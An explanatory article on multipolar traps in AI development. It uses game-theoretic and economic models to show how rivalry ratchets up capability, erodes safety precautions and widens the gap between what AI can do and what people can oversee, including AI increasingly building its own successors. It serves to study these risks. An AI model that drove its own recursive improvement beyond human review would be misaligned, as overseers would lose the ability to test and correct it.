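# Multipolar traps: how competition can ratchet up technological capability without anyone seeking self-improvement

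## What is a multipolar trap, and when does it act as a ratchet?

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several actors, each doing what is best for itself, reach a result they all like less than one they could have reached together. "Multipolar" means that there are several independent decision-makers and none can set rules for the rest. Shops in a price war and states in an arms race can both fall into such a trap. Much of the recent writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments compete to build the most capable systems. One argument in this literature is that competition can act as a ratchet, pushing a technology's capability upward round after round while the means of overseeing it fall behind, even though no person, firm or machine sets out to build something that improves itself.

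### Where the idea comes from

The term spread through *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on July 30, 2014. Moloch is a god of the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers sacrificed children. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for the force that keeps people doing things they all hate. The label was still in use in 2025, when it appeared in an AI paper. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *"Moloch's bargain"?*, traced that paper's "Moloch" back to Alexander's essay.

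Alexander went through fourteen cases, from sweatshops to college degrees. In one of them, rats settle on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to look for food then leaves more offspring than the others. After some generations, all the sects forage full time and none makes art, so none has gained on its rivals. Alexander saw the same pattern in the other intense competitions on his list. Someone finds a way to trade a valued thing for an advantage, the rest must copy the trade or lose, and the advantage vanishes once everybody has it. Ruby and Ravid call this a bad Nash equilibrium in *Moloch*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum. In a Nash equilibrium, no actor can gain by changing only its own choice.

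The essay draws on three older ideas. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and for which Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. Each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). The second is the tragedy of the commons, which Garrett Hardin popularized. Each farmer gains by grazing a cow on shared pasture, but the pasture fails once too many farmers do so. The third is the security dilemma from international relations, in which a state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too and nobody ends up safer.

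Alexander thought four things had kept such traps in check so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expected new technology to weaken the first three, because each new technique gives competitors another chance to trade something valuable for an advantage. He doubted that coordination could make up for the loss.

### Two developers and five rounds

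In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to go fast or to go slow and spend time on tests and safeguards. The payoffs in the table measure how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's listed first.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slow, A gets 3 for going slow and 4 for going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 for going slow and 2 for going fast. Going fast is one point better in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both go fast. Each gets 2 without having made a mistake, although each would have gotten 3 if both had gone slow. A promise to go slow would not help by itself, since each would still gain a point by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs in the same order would produce one.

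Now suppose the two developers play five rounds, and each fast choice permanently raises a developer's capability by one level. Both start at level 0 and know that the fifth round is the last. In that round, both go fast because there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone. In the fourth round, they know that both will go fast in the fifth whatever they do now, so they go fast then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies all the way back to the first round. After five rounds, each developer is at level 5 with 10 points. If both had gone slow throughout, each would have 15 points and still be at level 0.

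Restraint by one developer does little here to hold back the frontier, the highest level that any developer has reached. If A goes slow in the third round only, A finishes with 9 points at level 4 and B with 12 points at level 5. If A goes slow in all five rounds, A gets 5 points and B gets 20. The frontier ends at level 5 in both cases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, makes a similar point about real AI companies: a pause by one would change who is in front and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

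Backward induction predicts five fast rounds out of five, but people usually follow it less strictly. It requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and to stay certain even after seeing the other act irrationally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who play long games of known length mostly behave as if they did not know when the game would end, except in the last few rounds.

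*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and suggests that niceness would have a good chance if players were 95 percent selfish. The example allows a rough check. If A switches from fast to slow, it loses one point and B gains two, whatever B does. A will therefore switch only if it values each of B's points at more than half of one of its own, which is far above 5 percent. Nintil's view holds up better when the game is repeated, because even a slight chance that the rival will return restraint can make it sensible for a selfish player to hold back for many rounds.

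### What makes a trap a ratchet

In a ratchet, each round of competition adds capability that the competitors keep, so the next round starts from a higher level. Most multipolar traps don't work this way. Overfishing depletes a resource, so each season starts with fewer fish, and competition fades when too few remain to cover the cost of fuel. In Ruby and Ravid's example, scientists spend more and more hours on grant applications because their peers do, and nobody wins more money. Their effort rises but doesn't accumulate. If a funder capped the length of applications, the scientists would get their hours back, whereas capability that a developer has already built is harder to undo.

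Both kinds of process can occur in the same industry. As fish stocks shrink, boat owners may fit bigger engines to reach the fish before their neighbors do, and they keep the engines.

A multipolar trap acts as a ratchet only if competitors gain from being ahead of others, not just from being good enough. If a fixed level were enough, they would stop improving once they reached it. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models AI developers whose success is measured by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a developer's system wins, and finds that the frontier becomes more crowded over time. The trap is easy to see with win rates, because they all stay the same if every developer improves equally. However, the model assumes that developers are rewarded for relative position, so it is not evidence that this motivates them.

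The gains must also last. Economists call something that accumulates a stock, and something that has to be produced afresh, like the scientists' hours, a flow. Knowledge of how to train AI systems is a stock. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. No developer has to rediscover those methods before starting on the next system.

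Finally, each round has to begin from the level reached in the last one. In the example, a developer at level 1 leads in the first round if its rival has stayed at 0. By the second round both developers are at level 1, and one that stays there falls behind. Keeping even with a rival through five rounds means climbing five levels, which neither developer wanted for their own sake.

### How this differs from deliberate self-improvement

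People who worry about runaway AI progress usually have a different process in mind, deliberate self-improvement, in which an AI system or its developer uses the system to build a better version of it. When the process repeats, it is usually called recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, when he argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

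Later writers define the term differently. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in mid-2026 that AI had not reached that point. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a population of AI researchers, such as 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed, rather than one machine editing itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts arrangements that include human staff if each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next, which comes close to a ratchet. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people apply the term even more broadly, to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost everything since the dawn of humanity.

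A ratchet differs from deliberate self-improvement in what the participants want. Someone who pursues self-improvement wants a better successor and uses the present system to get it. In a ratchet, each competitor wants to avoid falling behind. It may work hard on its next product, but no one is aiming for the long-term rise in capability across the whole field.

A ratchet can also work without acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much faster new improvements arrive when the existing stock of technology grows by 1 percent. If they arrive more than 1 percent faster, with staff and computing power held fixed, growth speeds up by itself. In traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1 percent. In the five-round example it is zero, because a fast choice adds one level whether the developer is at level 0 or level 4, yet capability still rises.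 For AI, the economists estimate that each one-unit gain on a standard capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to sustain an acceleration. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent and rising. If that is about right, progress still depends heavily on the people, money and chips that developers put in, all of which rivalry can increase.

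AI is no longer a clear example of a ratchet that works without anyone seeking self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists several startups that are pursuing it and notes that the largest AI companies also have it in mind. Rivalry may be part of the reason. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, one participant traced severe harms to competitive pressure, including pressure to proceed unwisely toward recursive self-improvement. This is one person's comment, but the reasoning is easy to model.

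Conitzer considers two players who each decide whether to start the process. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who does it and an expected damage of *r* to both. If the damages add up, the outcome depends on *r*. Both players start when *r* is 1/4 or 3/4, but at 1/4 they end up better off than if neither had started, while at 3/4 they end up worse off, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. At 3/2, starting hurts even the player who does it, so neither starts. The trap exists only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1.

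If the first attempt would already ruin everything, so that a second adds no danger, the game with *r* at 3/2 has two equilibria: neither player starts, or both do, since holding back alone no longer prevents the disaster. Conitzer compares this to neighbors in a house that may be extremely flammable. They have always lit small candles, and when one day the shops sell only large ones, each still expects the other to light one. A ratchet could likewise bring competitors to a round where the stakes have changed but their habits from earlier rounds persist.

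### Three claims to test

The case for a ratchet in technology rests on three claims, and any of them could fail while the others held.

Competition can lead developers to reach higher levels of capability, or reach them sooner, than they would without rivals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI development as a choice between restraint and advance, in which one actor's speed presses the others to speed up. Rivalry does not always have this effect. In the model of *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, two developers choose their capabilities and then their prices. Competition can reduce what each earns from a further gain in capability, so they may develop less of it.

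Another claim is that the race persists although nobody wants its result. The race itself cannot establish this, because developers would also race if they liked the result, as Conitzer's players do when *r* is 1/4. Other evidence of what they want is needed, such as Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That statement is consistent with a trap, although a company risks little by making it while there is no way to verify a slowdown.

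The remaining claim is that rivalry alone will widen the oversight gap, the distance between what a technology can do and what people can test, understand, monitor and enforce rules on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns of a similar lag from recursive self-improvement, which may speed up capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. The gap grows only if capabilities advance faster than oversight. If the frontier rises one level per round and overseers learn to handle half a level per round, the gap widens by two and a half levels over five rounds. If overseers also manage a full level per round, the gap stays the same, however fast the developers race.

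## How can rivalry keep raising capability when nobody aims at self-improvement?

In the five-round example, every fast choice added exactly one level. Real competition can also make the next step larger or easier. A developer may react to a rival's gains, copy and recombine what others have found, reinvest the money it earns from being ahead, or use current technology to build the next. Each of these is a feedback loop, in which the result of one round becomes an input to the next. None of them requires anyone to want a machine that improves itself, although developers now deliberately use AI to make better AI, which comes close to self-improvement.

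### Reacting to a rival's gains

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race describes two countries with levels of arms x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms increase, and k measures how strongly that country reacts to the other's arms. The term −ax slows the increase as the country's own arms pile up, an effect Richardson put down to fatigue and expense. The constant g is a "grievance" that leads the country to arm regardless of what the other side has. The second equation describes the other country in the same way, with its own constants.

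Suppose both countries start from zero with a = 0.2, g = 1 and the same k. Then x and y stay equal, and the equation becomes dx/dt = (k − 0.2)x + 1. If neither country reacted to the other (k = 0), each would level off at 5, where fatigue of 0.2 × 5 cancels the grievance. With k = 0.15, each levels off at 20, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. Mutual reaction has quadrupled the arms with no change in the grievances. With k = 0.25, the coefficient of x is positive and growth never stops. If time is measured in years, each country has about 34 units after 20 years and 224 after 50, compared with 13 and 18 when k is 0.15.

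A race between two countries settles whenever restraint outweighs reaction (ab > kl). *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) points out that three countries can race without limit even if any two of them alone would settle. For example, with k = 0.15 and a restraint of 0.2, the arms of two identical countries level off at 20. If a third identical country joins, each country has two rivals to react to, so its total reaction rises to 0.30 and arms keep growing.

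Whether the model carries over to a race in knowledge depends on a. According to Smith, a could stand for fatigue, as Richardson thought, for the speed at which a country moves toward the level of arms it wants, or for the inertia of a bureaucracy. Weapons also wear out, but a method for training AI systems doesn't, and learning many others doesn't make researchers forget it. If a were zero, even the weakest reaction to a rival would make capability grow without limit, and with no reaction at all it would still rise by g every year.

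The difference is clearest when rivalry cools. Suppose two countries have reached 100 with k = 0.25, and k then falls to 0.15. Their arms shrink toward 20, at first by 4 units a year (0.05 × 100 − 1). Two AI developers in the same position might stop paying for new research, but they would still know everything they knew at 100. They would also still face something like Richardson's fatigue, because they have to pay for electricity, salaries and replacement chips, and discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. These pressures mostly slow further progress without undoing earlier gains.

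The evidence for Richardson's model is thin even for arms races, which it was designed to explain. Richardson found that military spending by the two alliances that went to war in 1914 had grown exponentially since 1908, and took that as support. But spending can also grow exponentially for reasons inside each country, such as the influence of its arms industry, with no reaction to the rival. Smith reports that most surveys found only limited evidence for stable equations of this type. The model seemed to fit India and Pakistan better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Rising capability at two AI companies therefore doesn't prove that either is reacting to the other. Richardson himself called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so competitors who do stop to think may behave differently.

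### Copying and recombining results

A developer can also gain from a rival without being pressured by it. It can read the rival's published papers, hire its former staff, learn from a leak, or build on a model whose weights the rival has released. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Copying alone only lets the follower catch up, but the most advanced capability rises when the follower adds something of its own and the leader copies that in turn.

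Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and an improvement worth 1 unit at either one leads to 0.6 units of further improvement there in the next development cycle and 0.5 units at the other. These figures already allow for later improvements being harder to find.

| | From 1 unit at A | From 1 unit at B |
|---|---|---|
| Next gain at A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Next gain at B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

On its own, A would turn 1 unit of improvement into 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.22, until the effect died away. With B connected, the unit becomes 1.1 in the next cycle (0.6 at A and 0.5 at B), then 1.21, then 1.33. The factor of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in the table, and the total is multiplied by it each cycle once the pattern has settled. Improvements amplify each other if this eigenvalue is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Neither developer could get above 1 alone. If secrecy cut the cross-gain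 from 0.5 to 0.3, the eigenvalue would be 0.9, and improvements would fade for the pair as well.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a fuller model on this idea. Each developer has a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, which works like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Here a, which had a different meaning in Richardson's equations, is the amount by which better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. For a group of developers, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix like the one above replaces R.

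In the basic version of the model, extra effort makes capability climb faster but leaves R unchanged, because it speeds up both the feedback and the exhaustion of easy discoveries. A race that only makes developers hire more people and buy more chips would therefore not make progress self-amplifying. The race would have to change how much AI contributes to research, how much of that contribution gets through, or how much developers learn from each other. Rivalry may well reduce learning between developers, since a developer that wants to stay ahead has reason to keep its methods secret. Rapid progress is also weak evidence that R exceeds 1, because extra effort alone can produce it.

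Burtsev runs the model for three kinds of competition. The table gives the years until some developer reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a set of important tasks. It also gives the further years until artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs far better on the same tasks. Effort is relative to a reference value of 1. The delay is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research.

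| Kind of competition | Effort | Delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Among the closed laboratories, one starts exactly at the threshold on its own, two start below it, and they exchange little. In the open ecosystem, all three developers are below the threshold on their own but learn a great deal from each other. In global competition, rival blocs spend more and exchange less, and the largest eigenvalue is about 1.15.

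The open ecosystem moves from AGI to ASI in less than half the time the closed laboratories take, although its developers put in less effort and wait longer for improvements to return to them. The stronger exchange between these developers must account for the difference. The comparison with global competition is harder to interpret because effort, delay and exchange all affect the result.

None of these figures is a forecast. Burtsev sets present capability at 0, AGI at 0.5, ASI at 0.8 and the limit of the current research approach at 1. In the model's baseline, where AI doesn't help with research, AGI arrives in 2050, in line with expert surveys. The values for the strength of the feedback and the rate at which research gets harder are illustrative, since nobody has measured either directly.

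Whatever the exact values in the model, R drops below 1 as research approaches its limit. Amplification then stops, but the capability already gained remains, which is the property that matters for a ratchet. Feedback can also speed up progress when R stays below 1 throughout. In one such run, ASI arrived about 22 years earlier than in the baseline.

### Reinvesting what a lead brings in

A competitor that is ahead earns money it can use to stay ahead. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop in a single company, where a more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to build a still more capable model. The same loop can operate across a whole economy.

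The economists measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent more capability brings 0.5 percent more revenue, 1 percent more revenue brings 1 percent more spending on chips, and 1 percent more spending brings 0.8 percent more capability. A 1 percent gain in capability then leads to a further gain of 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 percent. If customers stopped paying more for better models, the loop's strength would fall to zero, however much extra chips improved capability.

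AI developers can spend more than they earn because outside investors supply most of the money. An investor who expects one or two developers to take most of the market will want to back the likely winners, so a small lead in capability can bring a large lead in funding. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect are consistent with this. Revenue at AI companies has grown roughly threefold a year, staff at leading developers two- to threefold, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. But investors who simply expected AI to be profitable could produce the same growth without a race.

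### Using today's technology to make tomorrow's

A chipmaker's engineers use this year's computers to design next year's processors, but none of those computers modifies itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applies the same idea to AI. He distinguishes a self-improving agent, which is a single AI system that rewrites itself, from "recursive technology improvement", in which many separate tools and teams each speed up some part of AI research and together produce better AI. The improvement is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents".

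Drexler argues that AI research can speed up without a self-rewriting agent, though it might one day produce one. The research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better model designs and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. He thinks putting all these skills inside one agent would be harder than automating them separately and would bring no gain in performance.

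The distinction concerns where improvement happens, whatever people intend. One team may automate testing to save money while another automates chip design to meet a deadline. Together they speed up the next generation of AI, though neither set out to. A company could also plan the whole process. Drexler also expected such a process to be easy to control, because people could supervise the finished products closely without slowing down basic research. That expectation is less secure if competition leaves less time for testing.

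Cunningham and colleagues work out the conditions under which using AI in AI research would make progress accelerate by itself. Their central feedback loop involves algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. Better efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that improves efficiency.

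The threshold of about 15 percent follows from this loop. In the data the economists use, efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. The loop can sustain an acceleration only if those 4.5 points in turn at least double research effort, which means each point must raise effort by at least about 15 percent.

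Their estimate of 9 percent for recent years comes from one comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points above the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold. The economists think that even fourfold is probably too high, but the 9 percent is also an average over a period in which the gain per point was rising.

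The calculation assumes that staff, chips and data stay fixed, but in a race all three grow. The economists' fuller model also includes loops that run through money, and acceleration sustains itself once all the loops add up to more than 1. At 9 percent per point, the use of AI in research contributes about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5, where 6.5 converts efficiency into index points). Investment in chips and data would have to contribute the remaining 0.4, which Cunningham and colleagues leave for later work. Their finding that the loops were not yet strong enough therefore applies only to AI as a research tool, and nobody has yet estimated the contribution from investment.

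Bottlenecks could limit the total gain. Suppose that two kinds of computation each make up half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45 percent, but it can never fall by more than half until someone improves the other kind too. Progress would come in a spurt and then slow down. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts similar friction everywhere. As developers assign more computing power and AI agents to a problem, more of the work is wasted or duplicated, so progress ends up closer to linear than exponential, which is still enough for rivalry to keep raising capability.

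### What keeps the ratchet from slipping back

Some ingredients of capability are harder to take back than others. Published methods are the hardest, because no one can make thousands of researchers forget them. Released weights are nearly as hard, because a developer can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines. It could delete weights it never released, but its staff would still know how to train the model again.

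Computing power lasts for years. If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold in a year and all orders then stop, developers still have more than three times the computing power they started with, and they lose it only as the chips fail. Opposition to new construction works even more slowly than a halt in orders. Cunningham and colleagues note that local resistance stopped at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026. This held back growth but did not affect the machines already in use.

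Trained staff take their skills with them when they change employers, so the collapse of one developer might spread its know-how among the others. Skills can still fade if people stop practicing them, and using AI makes this more likely. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not personally written any code for about five months. A team of such employees would have to relearn part of the job if it went back to older tools, and it would also work more slowly.

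The evidence on how much customers depend on AI is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that chatbots are worth far more to users than AI companies earn from them, so users would suffer a real loss if chatbots were withdrawn and would probably complain loudly. Yet in a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. This suggests that many businesses could still have done without AI at the time.

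Richardson's restraining term is thus close to zero for published knowledge and well above zero for hardware and skills. If investment stopped, the frontier might fall back somewhat as machines failed and teams broke up. It would not return to its level before the race, and a developer could restart from what everyone had already published.

### Does the premise still describe AI?

The premise that nobody seeks self-improvement no longer fits the leading AI developers. Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI. In May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI has written of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, and the Japanese organization Sakana AI has opened a laboratory to study it. When OpenAI published two pieces on recursive self-improvement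 in one day, one detailing how its own researchers use coding agents, Willison (2026) joked that the term had become the company's new AGI. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI. He doesn't measure how much of the speedup comes from this. His claim doesn't contradict the estimate of 9 percent, which relies on a survey from earlier in the year. A loop can also speed up progress a great deal without being strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

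AI now does much of the labor of improving AI, but people still direct the work and supply most of the judgment. At Anthropic, people choose the problems and decide which results to trust, and human review of code has become a bottleneck because AI writes code faster than people can read it. The company tested its models on 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model proposed a better next step 64 percent of the time. Where the researcher's next move had been a good one, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

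Frontier AI can advance quickly while people do nearly all the work, as it did recently. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, and the amount of code per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. Yet algorithmic efficiency across the industry and the research effort behind it were each roughly tripling every year. Establishing whether rivalry caused this progress would require comparing how developers behave with and without competitors.

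Reaction, copying and reinvestment also work in much the same way whether people or machines do the research. If a law barred the use of AI in AI research, developers would still watch each other, read each other's papers and spend their earnings on chips. They would raise capability more slowly, but for the same reasons.

The overall pace can continue even if nobody wants it. Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all" and calls for the whole industry to slow down, but his company still uses AI to build AI.

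A deliberate program to automate AI research gives regulators something to look for, because it has staff, a budget and a share of the company's chips. When competition raises capability through ordinary research alone, regulators have no obvious place to intervene, because each project looks like normal business. Cunningham and colleagues include spending on AI that does research among the figures that companies could publish. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports. Researchers could share this information without revealing the methods that help a rival catch up.

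A strong enough internal loop could even end the competition that drives a ratchet. The gap in capability between Burtsev's closed laboratories gradually widens because the one with the strongest loop gains a little more in every cycle. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in capability. The five-round race stays close only if each developer can match the other's last gain before the next round. Once rivals can't keep up, the leader no longer has to react to them, and how fast the frontier rises depends on what the leader wants.

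## Why do competitors race when all would gain from going slower?

In the five-round example, going fast earned one point more than going slow, whatever the rival did. The example assumed that advantage, but several models of AI races derive it from what developers want and what they give up for safety. These models disagree on some points that matter for policy, such as whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

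### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several developers competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish their AIs, so their precautions make no difference.

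A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. The follower is indifferent between the two when

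s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

If the leader chose a safety level above Δ/e, the follower would gain by choosing a lower one. Safety also can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

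The second case is a multipolar trap. The leader expects 0.6 and the follower 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). If both took every precaution, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5, so both would be better off. But the follower could then cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and expect almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. The leader has to cut its own safety first to prevent this. When enmity is 1, the situation is closer to plain conflict, since the follower gets nothing from a safe victory by the leader and so has nothing to gain from a more careful race.

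A large lead makes the race safe, because a leader ahead by at least e can take every precaution and still win. When developers quickly learn each other's methods, leads stay small, so in this model the leader takes few precautions.

Knowing everyone's capability also makes things worse. If developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level s, and each of n developers wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the highest possible capability, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, developers choose full safety.

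The table shows the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five developers | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A developer that doesn't know its position has to pick one level of safety for every situation, while one that knows it is in a close race cuts safety sharply. Making everyone's capability public can be safer than each developer knowing only its own when enmity is low and capability counts for little.

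Adding developers usually makes a disaster more likely, but it can make one less likely when each developer knows only its own capability. In that case the weak developers take the risks, and a weak developer is less likely to win when it has more competitors. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two developers to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

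Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and mergers, and steering research toward methods where skimping on safety saves little time. They also describe a "ratchet effect" in which each developer trims its precautions a little in response to the others until nobody gains by trimming further. Their model holds capability fixed, so it explains why a race erodes safety but not why it would advance capability.

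### What happens when more developers join

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources, such as money and chips, between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive earlier and is more dangerous when it does.

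The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so if the others are racing anyway, it may as well try to win.

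An example with invented numbers shows how racing can be rational. Suppose AGI causes a catastrophe half the time, in which case every firm loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 80. A firm that builds AGI expects 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = −10, so it would prefer that nobody built it. Now suppose three rivals are already racing, and AGI is certain to arrive whether or not the firm joins them. If the firm stays out, it expects −50. If it joins and wins a quarter of the time, it expects −50 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 80 = −40. Joining is better by 10, and would be even if every firm lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, because the firm faces that loss either way. The calculation would change if joining made a catastrophe much more likely.

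Conitzer's neighbors in the flammable house are in a similar position, since each lights a candle only because the other will. The example may help explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. These executives also call for regulation, and Bueno de Mesquita concludes that a firm can want rules for the whole industry out of self-interest, because rules that also bind its rivals reduce the pressure to neglect safety.

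Limiting firms' resources may not make AGI safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. With only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety. A limit on chips in such a market could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests both reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

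Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that three other policies can help in some circumstances. Mergers concentrate resources in fewer firms, which then put less into speed. If a firm commits to caution and its rivals believe it, they slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. A public project that enters the race and puts safety first could influence private firms in a similar way.

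Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists behind that model, had earlier built one in which extra competitors reduce the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each developer decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger and improve the developer's chance of winning a prize, but if any developer crosses an unknown threshold, all of them perish.

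The least restrained developer therefore sets the risk for everyone. A stricter rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restraints until it catches up. All developers end up at the same level, and how dangerous that level can be depends only on the developer that values winning most, even if the others care far more about survival.

In Polborn's example, avoiding the catastrophe is worth ten times as much to each developer as the prize. If being 1 percent stronger than a rival improves a developer's odds against it by about 35 percent, his formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two developers, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. If the same advantage improves the odds by only about 3 percent, the chances are 7, 4 and 3 percent. A lone developer would take no risk in either case, because it would win the prize anyway.

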